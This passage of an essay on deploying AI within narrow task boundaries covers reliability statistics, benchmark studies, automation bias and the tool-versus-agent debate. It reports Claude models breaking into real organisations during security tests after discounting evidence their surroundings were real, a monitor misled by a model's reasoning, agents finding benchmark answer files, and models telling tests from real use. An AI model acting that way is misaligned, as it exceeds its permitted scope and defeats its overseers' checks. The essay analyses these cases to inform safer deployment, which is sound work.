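If a system fails at rate p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that failed once in 1,000 uses would get through 3,000 trials only about 5% of the time. So if the department runs 3,000 trials and sees no failure, it can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower than 1 in 1,000. In general, n clean trials give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about

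3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, because 5% is one in 20. Applied to the targets for the shop's refunds, the bank details and the strictest industrial systems, the rule gives these numbers:

| Job | Highest failure rate allowed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to $50 | 7.4% | about 40 |
| Refunds up to $500 | 0.8% | about 380 |
| Changes of bank details | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
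| Strictest industrial safety level | 0.001% | about 300,000 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the department would need 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. The system also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails once in 2,000 uses, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, compared with 74% for one that fails once in 10,000 uses.

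The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real work. Running 300 old requests ten times each doesn't count as 3,000 independent trials, because a model often fails the same request every time. Testing 3,000 honest requests also doesn't measure how the system treats a forged one. Somebody also has to mark the answers correctly. If confirming each change by phone costs $5, marking 3,000 trials costs $15,000, and marking 300,000 costs $1.5 million.

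If the department rewrites the model's instructions after a failure, the count starts again, since the new wording may cause errors that the old wording didn't. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the same point about repairs to ordinary software. It also shows that repairs bring diminishing returns, because the most common faults appear first. When engineers tested and repaired one military-style command and control system, its estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

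### Failures too rare to test for

Showing that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such a failure, by the 3/n rule. One machine would need about 340,000 years, and 10,000 machines running in parallel would need about 34 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli analyzed a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. If a system failed at that rate, testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average to see its first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

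Engineers hoped to save time by extrapolating from the failures they found and fixed early on. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. The first program failed on 98% of inputs after one repair and 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, it would meet the target after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would take 340,000 years to appear, and the corresponding waits for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

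Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead an observer to believe. For someone with no prior opinion, the chance that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours without failing, it must first run for a billion hours without failing. Someone who was already confident in the system could accept less testing, but nearly all of their final confidence would then come from their initial belief.

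A developer's good record justifies only modest initial confidence in its next system. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 92% chance (11/12) that the next one will also be reliable enough. They found that combining such a record with a long test without failures helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

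Some systems can be tested in a practical amount of time because they act rarely and testers can run them quickly. In Butler and Finelli's calculations, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input needs only 16 days of testing, compared with more than a million years for one that receives ten inputs a second. They caution that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to test, and that testers still have to decide whether each answer is right. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

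Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that much cheaper computing since 1993 has made far longer tests possible, but the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that marks the answers are correct. They also reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, that others had attributed to them. How much anyone can establish depends on the system and the available evidence.

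### What a narrow task adds

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. To calculate it, engineers need a definition of failure, a forecast of the demands on the system and a list of its operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that general AI agents lack all three, since an agent may encounter any web page or instruction and may reach the right result by an unsafe route. A task boundary helps to supply them. The refund assistant receives typed messages from logged-in customers about recent orders, so the shop can draw a fair sample of test cases from last year's messages. The shop couldn't do this for an assistant that handles "anything customers need", because it has no comparable record of those requests.

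A narrow task can also make the answers easier to check. Code can compare every refund with the price the customer paid, so it is practical for the shop to run 300,000 tests of that rule. The shop still needs people to judge whether the assistant's replies were misleading.

If the shop uses a fixed workflow, it can test some parts completely. The code might depend only on the model's choice among six categories and on three yes-or-no checks, for the delivery date, the warehouse scan and the spending limit. That makes 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, and a programmer can try them all.

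It may also be practical to prove mathematically that code this simple never pays a customer more than $50 in 30 days without approval, whatever the model requests. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are manageable only if engineers design the system for them from the start. For estimating reliability, they similarly advise keeping the number of interacting components low. The proof would not cover the model's choice of category, which still needs statistical testing.

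Littlewood and Strigini also note that a proof can contain a mistake, and that it applies to a formal description rather than to the system in the world. If the order database lists the wrong price, code that provably refunds the listed price will still pay the wrong amount. In 1993 they thought proofs might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of none that qualified. By 2011 the tools had improved, but nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

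### Reliability on a structured task and an open one

Rabanser and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of agent reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of 165 tasks in which an agent searches the web, reads files or runs code to find a short factual answer. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, in which the agent has a fixed set of tools for looking up and changing bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26.

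Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In other runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, injected faults into a fifth of the tool calls and changed the format of the data. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work, and used a language model to check whether the agents had broken any rules.

The researchers' consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the task's success rate. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0, while the invoice system that was right 90% of the time scores 0.64. Five runs give only a rough estimate of p, so a task with a true success rate of 50% would average 0.2 rather than 0, because some sets of five runs come out lopsided by chance. An early draft used a different formula that gave a zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree, so its consistency scores of 30% to 75% were too low. Princeton's *AI Agent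 Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' online dashboard, explains the correction.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only a little. On the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because a model that nearly always fails is also consistent. The least accurate model, for example, has the fifth-highest score for consistent outcomes. Weak models therefore start with a high score on this measure, which leaves later models less room to improve.

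The four dimensions of reliability improved unevenly:

- **Consistency** remained low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA.
- **Predictability** improved in one respect. Newer models, particularly Anthropic's, gave confidence ratings closer to their true success rates. On GAIA they got no better at telling which tasks they would fail.
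- **Robustness** was high when tools failed or data changed format. Rewording the instructions did more damage, and how much depended on the model.
- **Safety** improved, with newer models breaking fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were still the commonest violation, which is bad news for a refund assistant.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can do a task in more ways. A company with a simple job may therefore gain little consistency from buying the most capable model.

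Reliability improved moderately on one benchmark, τ-bench, but barely on the other, GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rewording the instructions hardly affected most of the leading models on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. According to the researchers, this is because a reworded airline request still leads to one of a few valid sequences of actions, while a reworded research question can send the agent on a different search.

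This supports the idea that AI is more reliable on narrow tasks but doesn't prove it, because the benchmarks also differ in difficulty, scoring and the software around the model, and the airline set is small. Even if an agent got all 26 tasks right, we could conclude only that its failure rate was probably below 11%. A better experiment would give one agent the same requests twice, first with broad tools and then inside a task boundary. Hong and colleagues came closer when they added rule-enforcing code to an airline agent, but they reported success rates and rule violations rather than consistency.

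As of late November 2026, the newest models on the dashboard were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and it had no results for the autumn's leading models. Princeton also reports that the test software had left GAIA's answers in a file that agents could access, and that many agents had found copies online. The researchers blocked both routes before the final version. A company that tests a system on last year's invoices likewise has to keep the recorded totals where the system can't access them.

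### Measuring calibration and abstention

A company that wants its system to hand doubtful cases to a person needs to know whether the system's confidence ratings predict whether it is right. To measure calibration, testers group cases with similar ratings and compare each group's average rating with the share of cases the system got right. If it is right on only 55% of the cases it rated around 90%, it is overconfident. Testers can also measure discrimination, which is how well the ratings separate the system's successes from its failures. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

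Testing abstention directly is more useful to the person setting the handover rule. Suppose the refund assistant gets 900 of 1,000 test requests right, and the shop lets it keep the 700 it is most confident about and passes the other 300 to staff. If the assistant tends to be more confident when it is right, those 700 might include only seven errors, for 99% accuracy. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, they will include about 70 errors, and staff will handle 300 extra requests while accuracy on the 700 stays at 90%.

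On τ-bench, most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested gained no more accuracy from skipping the tasks they were least sure of than from skipping tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. All the models were overconfident on τ-bench, but on GAIA they were better calibrated and most could use their confidence to avoid some errors. By this measure, the models did worse on τ-bench, the structured benchmark, though 26 tasks is a small sample. A company can't assume that an agent will recognise its own mistakes just because its job is narrow.

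The researchers asked for confidence after the agent had finished, because that is the only method available to ordinary customers of these models. In a live system, the shop would have to ask before the money left its account, and the answers might differ. The shop should also choose the cut-off on one set of cases and test it on another, because a cut-off that happens to suit the first set will look better than it is.

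The 3/n rule then applies to the cases the system keeps. If it keeps 70% of all cases and the failure rate among those must be below 1 in 1,000, the company needs about 4,300 test cases to get 3,000 that the system keeps.

### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models, including the newest from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers ran every question six times and calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

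The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter test, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score of 92.4%. If errors had been random, the five would have averaged about 60%, so their failures were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

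A company can exclude questions that always fail only if it can identify them beforehand. Nobody could have done that here, because the model usually failed just one question in a family and answered very similar ones correctly. Broad categories, such as questions with images, are easier to exclude. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. The best nine models scored 83% to 97% on families that used only text and 64% to 89% on those with pictures. The refund assistant's rule against attachments would avoid this weakness.

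Different companies' models also tended to fail the same question. In one family of four question variants, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant and made few errors on the other three. A second model from a rival developer may therefore be a weaker backup than it appears. Littlewood and Strigini described this problem in 1993 for programs written by separate teams, which fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone.

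These error rates don't apply to ordinary requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but the researchers didn't test them on the variants or ask them to repeat their answers. The exam is therefore no evidence that a person would be more consistent than the best models.

### Whether better models make reliability testing unnecessary

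While agents still make mistakes, two with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are, as the two invoice systems did. A model that never made a mistake would also be consistent and could safely express full confidence every time, so some people conclude that developers should just make models more capable and that reliability will follow. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for a perfect model, but answer that present agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

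Kelly and colleagues' results give the objection more support. Scores on the strict test generally rose with capability, from 19% for the weakest model to 92% for the best, and from 50% to 74% between two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. More reasoning time also raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 63% to 81%, though almost all the gain was on text and symbols rather than images.

The exceptions included Google's flagship Carbon, which scored lower than its mid-range Neon, and Claude Opus 5.5, which scored lower than the smaller Sonnet 5.5, largely because Opus refused some harmless questions. A refusal counts as a failure on the exam, but in a narrow deployment it may only mean that the case goes to a person, so a company might reasonably prefer a lower-ranked model for some jobs.

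Even the best model got 2.2% of single answers wrong, on questions chosen to be awkward, and the bank-details job allows an error rate of only 0.1%. Future models may well reach that rate on the department's own cases, but the department would still need about 3,000 trials without an error to confirm it. Testing also takes more work as models improve, because mistakes become rarer. In 3,000 trials, a model with a 2.2% error rate makes about 66 mistakes from which the department can learn what goes wrong, while a model with a 0.1% error rate makes about three.

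## Keeping a running system inside its limits

Tests before launch cover the requests a company expected and the model it had at the time. After launch, the online shop starts selling furniture, customers find new ways to word a complaint, and the developer replaces the model, so the shop has to keep checking that its refund assistant stays inside the task boundary and meets its reliability target there. Tests before launch are also becoming less informative. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed until after launch.

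### Watching for drift

Ordinary code can't catch a request whose meaning falls outside the boundary, but the model can help. The programmers can add a seventh category, "none of these", to the six in the shop's fixed workflow and send every request in it to staff. If that category grows from 2% of requests to 10%, customers are asking for something nobody foresaw when setting the boundary.

Handovers reveal only the problems that the code or the model detected. Staff therefore also need to read a random sample of the cases the assistant completed alone, using a log that records each request, the data the assistant received, what it did and which version of the model was running. They can then notice drift, a gradual change in the requests or in how well the system handles them.

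Suppose the assistant normally gets 1% of cases wrong, and staff read 100 completed cases a week and investigate whenever they find four or more errors. They will have about one false alarm a year. If the error rate rises to 5%, they have a 74% chance of noticing in the first week. To notice a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% in the bank-details job as quickly, the accounts department would have to check 1,000 changes a week.

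Without this kind of sampling, a system can perform badly for a long time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes how hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the overall rate. The data came from a single health system, and the model may have done better elsewhere.

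A model update can suddenly change the error rate. The new version may be better on average and still fail on requests that the old one handled. If the supplier allows it, the shop can keep the old version until it has repeated its tests on the new one. It can also run the new version on live requests without letting it pay anyone, and have staff review the cases where the two versions disagree. This comparison costs little, but it misses any mistake that both versions make.

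### The ironies of automation

When the assistant hands over a case or an alarm goes off, a person has to take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation makes people less ready to do this. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated the routine work and left operators to watch the machine and deal with emergencies.

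An operator who only watches a plant loses the skill to run it by hand. But operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. They also lack a sense of what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that sense, and someone responding to an alarm may not have that long.

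Monitoring a system is hard in itself. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators write down readings didn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

The more reliable a system is, the less reason its reviewers have to check carefully. Suppose a clerk reviews 200 changes of bank details a day. If the system gets 90% right, the clerk sees about 20 errors a day. If it gets 99.9% right, there is about one error a week, and a clerk who approves everything without looking will be right 99.9% of the time. Even occasional skipped checks can erase the savings. With a system that is right 99% of the time and a phone call that catches 99% of its errors, the department earns $3.90 per change. If clerks skip one call in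 ten, it loses $5.50 per change.

Bainbridge also noted that companies install a machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its work. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the doctors gained so little, but they may have rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

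Bainbridge's remedies include letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A clinic could have its doctors write some of their letters from scratch, and the accounts department could have clerks process a tenth of changes without the system. This takes time, and Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators get so little practice at work.

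She also set out when to rely on a person. If stopping is simple and inexpensive, the system should stop automatically. A person can take charge if the process can safely wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the process needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. By these rules, the shop's refunds should stop automatically because stopping them is easy. An agent that changes a live database should also stop automatically, because it can do a lot of damage while an engineer reads the alert.

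### Automation bias and lost skill in medicine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, with an error rate far higher than that of systems in clinical use, so the size of the effect in a real clinic is unknown.

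A system can also mislead people by raising no alarm. In a smaller study, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A company that asks staff to review only the cases its system flags should expect them to look less carefully at the rest.

Training doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. Half the doctors got the advice unaltered and averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The other half averaged 73.3%, after the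 researchers put errors into the advice for three of the six cases. The trial had no comparison group of untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

Warnings about particular cases may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 doctors. Some saw a traffic light and an accuracy rating beside each piece of advice, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from three other language models, so the method would be weaker on questions that models from different developers all tend to get wrong.

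The evidence on lost skill is mixed. In a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, 19 experienced doctors used AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a potentially precancerous growth, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so other changes may have affected the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, so the heavier workload could explain the fall.

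A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors didn't get significantly worse either, though three of them did 25 or fewer procedures after they stopped using AI.

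The two results may be compatible. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. Staff who handle the cases a narrow system hands over are in the Polish doctors' position, because the system is still doing the rest.

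People supervising an AI system can still do better than people working without one. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, also in Sánchez's review, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Automation bias is therefore a reason to measure how people perform with the system, including when it is wrong, instead of assuming they will catch its errors.

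### Driver assistance beyond its limits

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls a car's speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over. In 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating crashes in which Autopilot was in use. The agency found that people used Autopilot in areas where its capabilities were limited, and that many drivers didn't act to avoid a crash despite warnings from the car (Fortune, 2022).

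Some of those crashes were into stationary emergency vehicles. According to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*, onboard footage showed the emergency workers and their vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact. In 11 crashes, data showed that drivers took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds, although the car had detected their hands on the wheel. Nine of the 11 cars gave no warning about the driver's attention until the last minute before impact. Like a click on "approve" for a document, hands on the wheel are poor evidence that someone is paying attention.

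NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes, The Washington Times (2024) reported. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for how much Autopilot let them do. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. These counts show that many drivers failed to supervise Autopilot as it required, but not whether cars using it crash more often than others, because they don't include the miles driven safely.

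Tesla issued a recall to improve the warnings, and the agency opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported in September that a member of Congress had asked the agency to act on continued misuse of Autopilot and of Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system.

A carmaker that wants drivers to use a system only on certain roads can program it not to start anywhere else, just as a shop's payment code can block refunds above a set limit. If the carmaker only states the restriction in the manual, drivers decide for themselves where to use the system, and each uneventful trip on other roads makes the next one seem safer.

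### A boundary that existed only on paper

Even the people who run a system can be wrong about its limits. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test computers were connected to the internet.

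Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with the outside firm that had built the tests. Neither company knew about the open connection. Nobody had checked it carefully enough beforehand or watched the logs as the tests ran. Three of the incidents took place in April or later, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything either. The search missed some runs, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

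Anthropic first described the incidents as more an operational failure than a model failure. In September it concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test computers had been isolated as intended, but a more cautious model might have stopped when it noticed the mistake.

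Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused the tests and added a monitor that blocks suspicious actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It now asks testing partners to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions, which may be false. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

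Monitors and reviewers can fail too. When Anthropic tested a separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, the monitor missed the most worrying incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. In related work on training, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms.

In these tests, Anthropic had removed its normal safeguards and told the models to attack a target, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But any company can have a limit that is written down but not enforced. In Lee and colleagues' interviews at IBM, eight of the 35 developers worried that their agents would break the rules, and one said that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". A company can test its limits by regularly attempting what it has forbidden. The shop could have a program request a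 $50.01 refund on a dummy account every morning, and stop all payments if the refund goes through.

### Signs that a deployment is spreading

A narrow deployment can widen without anyone deciding to widen it. Managers can watch for these signs:

- Exceptions become permanent, such as a $200 refund limit "for the holidays" that is still in force in March.
- Staff approve almost everything within seconds, or fail to notice wrong cases that the company has planted among the real ones.
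- Users invent new uses. Customers ask the refund assistant which lamp to buy, and someone gives it access to the catalogue so that it can answer.
- The people who used to do the work leave, and nobody who remains has done it by hand for months.

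## What the restriction costs and the commercial pressure to drop it

Deployments expand because someone gains from the wider use. A shop that lets its refund assistant recommend lamps may sell more lamps, and a company that drops its human reviewers saves their wages. A company that keeps its limits gives up those gains and may also lose customers to a rival with looser limits.

### What people would give up

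Aguirre claims in Keep The Future Human that Tool AI can provide almost everything humanity wants, and that people "may lose surprisingly little" by ruling out other kinds of AI. He argues that people have barely begun to use the AI systems they already have. He also expects a restricted AI industry to remain enormous, with companies working to make smaller systems better and more varied instead of building ever larger ones.

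AlphaFold supports his claim for one kind of science. Predicting a protein's shape is a question with a fixed form, and biologists had already measured many thousands of shapes that a program could learn from. An open problem in mathematics has no such collection of solved examples, and its solution may come from a different branch of mathematics.

The big mathematical results of 2026 came from general models. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted on his blog. The conjecture, open since the late 1970s, concerns how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. In December, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported, Anthropic posted a paper signed by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

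A rule that allowed only narrow models would probably have delayed these results, but letting general models do only narrow jobs would not necessarily have done so. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and the invariant subspace result also passed computer checks. Mathematicians can therefore use such a model without trusting it or letting it do anything but write text. They still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, and the model's owner has to seal off the computer where it searches for a proof. Aguirre's proposal might sacrifice more benefits than a rule limiting general models to narrow jobs, because he would also cap computing power, and a low cap could rule out the most capable systems even if they only answered questions.

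A highly capable AI system can be useful with very little autonomy wherever people can easily check its results. Even when checking is slow, requiring human approval may add little delay. A proposed drug has to go through laboratory tests and then a clinical trial, which take years however quickly a model suggested it, so an afternoon of expert review hardly matters.

### Benefits that need autonomy

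Other benefits disappear if a person has to approve each step. A trading program that waits for approval may miss the trade, and a self-driving car has to brake before a person could respond. Sometimes there aren't enough people to approve every step. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones. Some jobs are worth automating only if nobody has to check the work, because checking takes as long as doing it.

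Most of these examples need autonomy in only one task, so a narrow deployment can provide the benefit if the system is reliable enough. A self-driving taxi is narrow, and its passengers don't have to supervise it. The restriction gives up a broader system that could take on a varied project lasting months, such as developing a product and finding customers for it, and decide for itself what to do next.

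Companies would pay a lot for such a system because it could replace salaried staff. Part of their gain would come at the staff's expense, so the restriction may cost companies more than it costs society as a whole. Aguirre expects a ban to prevent AI from replacing many jobs outright, but he thinks permitted systems would still displace many workers over a period of years.

### Why agents might outcompete tools

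Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that limits on autonomy are unstable for two reasons. Agents are worth more because they act, and they become more capable because they can choose what to learn from.

The economic half of the argument uses Amdahl's law. If a person's work takes up a share h of a process's total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a trading program spends half its time waiting for a human supervisor, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed.

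As AI improves, the time spent on human review matters more because it makes up a larger share of the job. Suppose a job takes ten hours, including an hour of human review. If AI halves the other nine hours, the job takes five and a half hours, and dropping the review would cut that by 18%. If AI reduces the nine hours to nine minutes, the job takes 69 minutes, and dropping the review would cut that by 87%.

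Reviewers may also stop improving the result. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of computer programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. People now mostly prepare the openings.

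Chess suits the argument because every game has a clear result and losing harms nobody. A hospital, by contrast, might keep a reviewer who rarely finds an error, because missing one could kill a patient. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

The other half of the argument is that a program can learn from fewer examples if it chooses them itself. A program that learns from whatever data people give it spends much of its effort on cases it already handles well, while one that chooses its next example can pick a case it is unsure about. Suppose a chemist has 1,000 solutions of increasing strength and wants the weakest one that kills a certain bacterium. Testing them in random order could take close to 1,000 tests. Starting in the middle and halving the remaining range after each result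 takes about ten. In simple problems like this, the number of tests needed to reach an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

A system may not be able to learn some skills without acting. A robot arm moving at random almost never grips an object, so a recording of its movements contains almost no successes to learn from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players and then became better than any of them by playing against itself.

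Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose not to act, and then it does what a tool would do. Given enough data, the best agent should therefore match the best tool when acting doesn't help and beat it when acting does. The proof assumes that the agent learns when not to act, and it compares the two only on success at the task. By the same reasoning, an employee with unlimited access to the company's bank account is at least as useful as one with none, but companies limit access because they can't be sure that every employee will leave the money alone.

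Much of what Gwern calls agency also happens inside the computer. The essay's examples include a network that chooses which parts of a sentence to focus on, how long to spend on a problem or which examples to train on. A system can do all of this and still only answer questions, and AlphaGo's practice games changed nothing outside the machine. So the learning half of the argument is stronger against limiting how developers train models than against limiting what companies let those models do. But MIRI's examples suggest that training and deployment are connected, because training models to finish tasks can also give them initiative that nobody asked for.

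### Whether a tool would recommend its own promotion

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a tool's own advice could turn it into an agent. Suppose a retailer asks a very capable planning tool for the best way to use the company's resources to raise profits. The tool is one of those resources, and probably the most effective one, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. Armstrong thinks this holds for almost any goal, and more strongly for more capable tools. The plan could do this without being explicit, either by making the tool an agent as a side effect or by getting managers to consult it constantly and always follow its advice.

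One reader replied that a tool told to do a limited job and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that kept going. Armstrong answered that a tool told to suggest a plan and then stop could still suggest a plan that would turn the tool into an agent.

A better defence is to limit the kinds of answer the tool can give. A route planner compares routes, and no route puts the planner in charge of the car. This works for any tool that chooses from a fixed list, such as the six categories in the shop's refund workflow. It doesn't work for business plans, because a language model asked for one can propose anything. The retailer's managers would have to notice and refuse any step that handed over control.

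Another reader asked how anyone would stop people from gradually making a tool more agentic when each addition seems like a good idea. This is closer to what has happened with coding agents. Experienced Claude Code users let it run with full automatic approval about twice as often as new users do. Growing trust is enough to explain this difference, without any persuasion by the model.

Gwern's argument about learning has held up fairly well, since models improved at coding and mathematics partly through reinforcement learning, in which they learn from their own attempts. But passive training also achieved more than the argument would suggest. Gwern notes that GPT-3, an OpenAI model that learned only by predicting text, was surprisingly good at imitating agents.

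The economic half of Gwern's argument is harder to judge. The essay lists Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* as the opposing view, that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency. Deployment in 2025 looked more like Drexler's prediction, since most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used structured workflows. But Gwern expected companies to prefer agents only if agents weren't considerably worse than tools, and in 2025 unsupervised agents often were considerably worse. The two predictions differ most about what companies will do once agents are reliable.

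### Two competing firms

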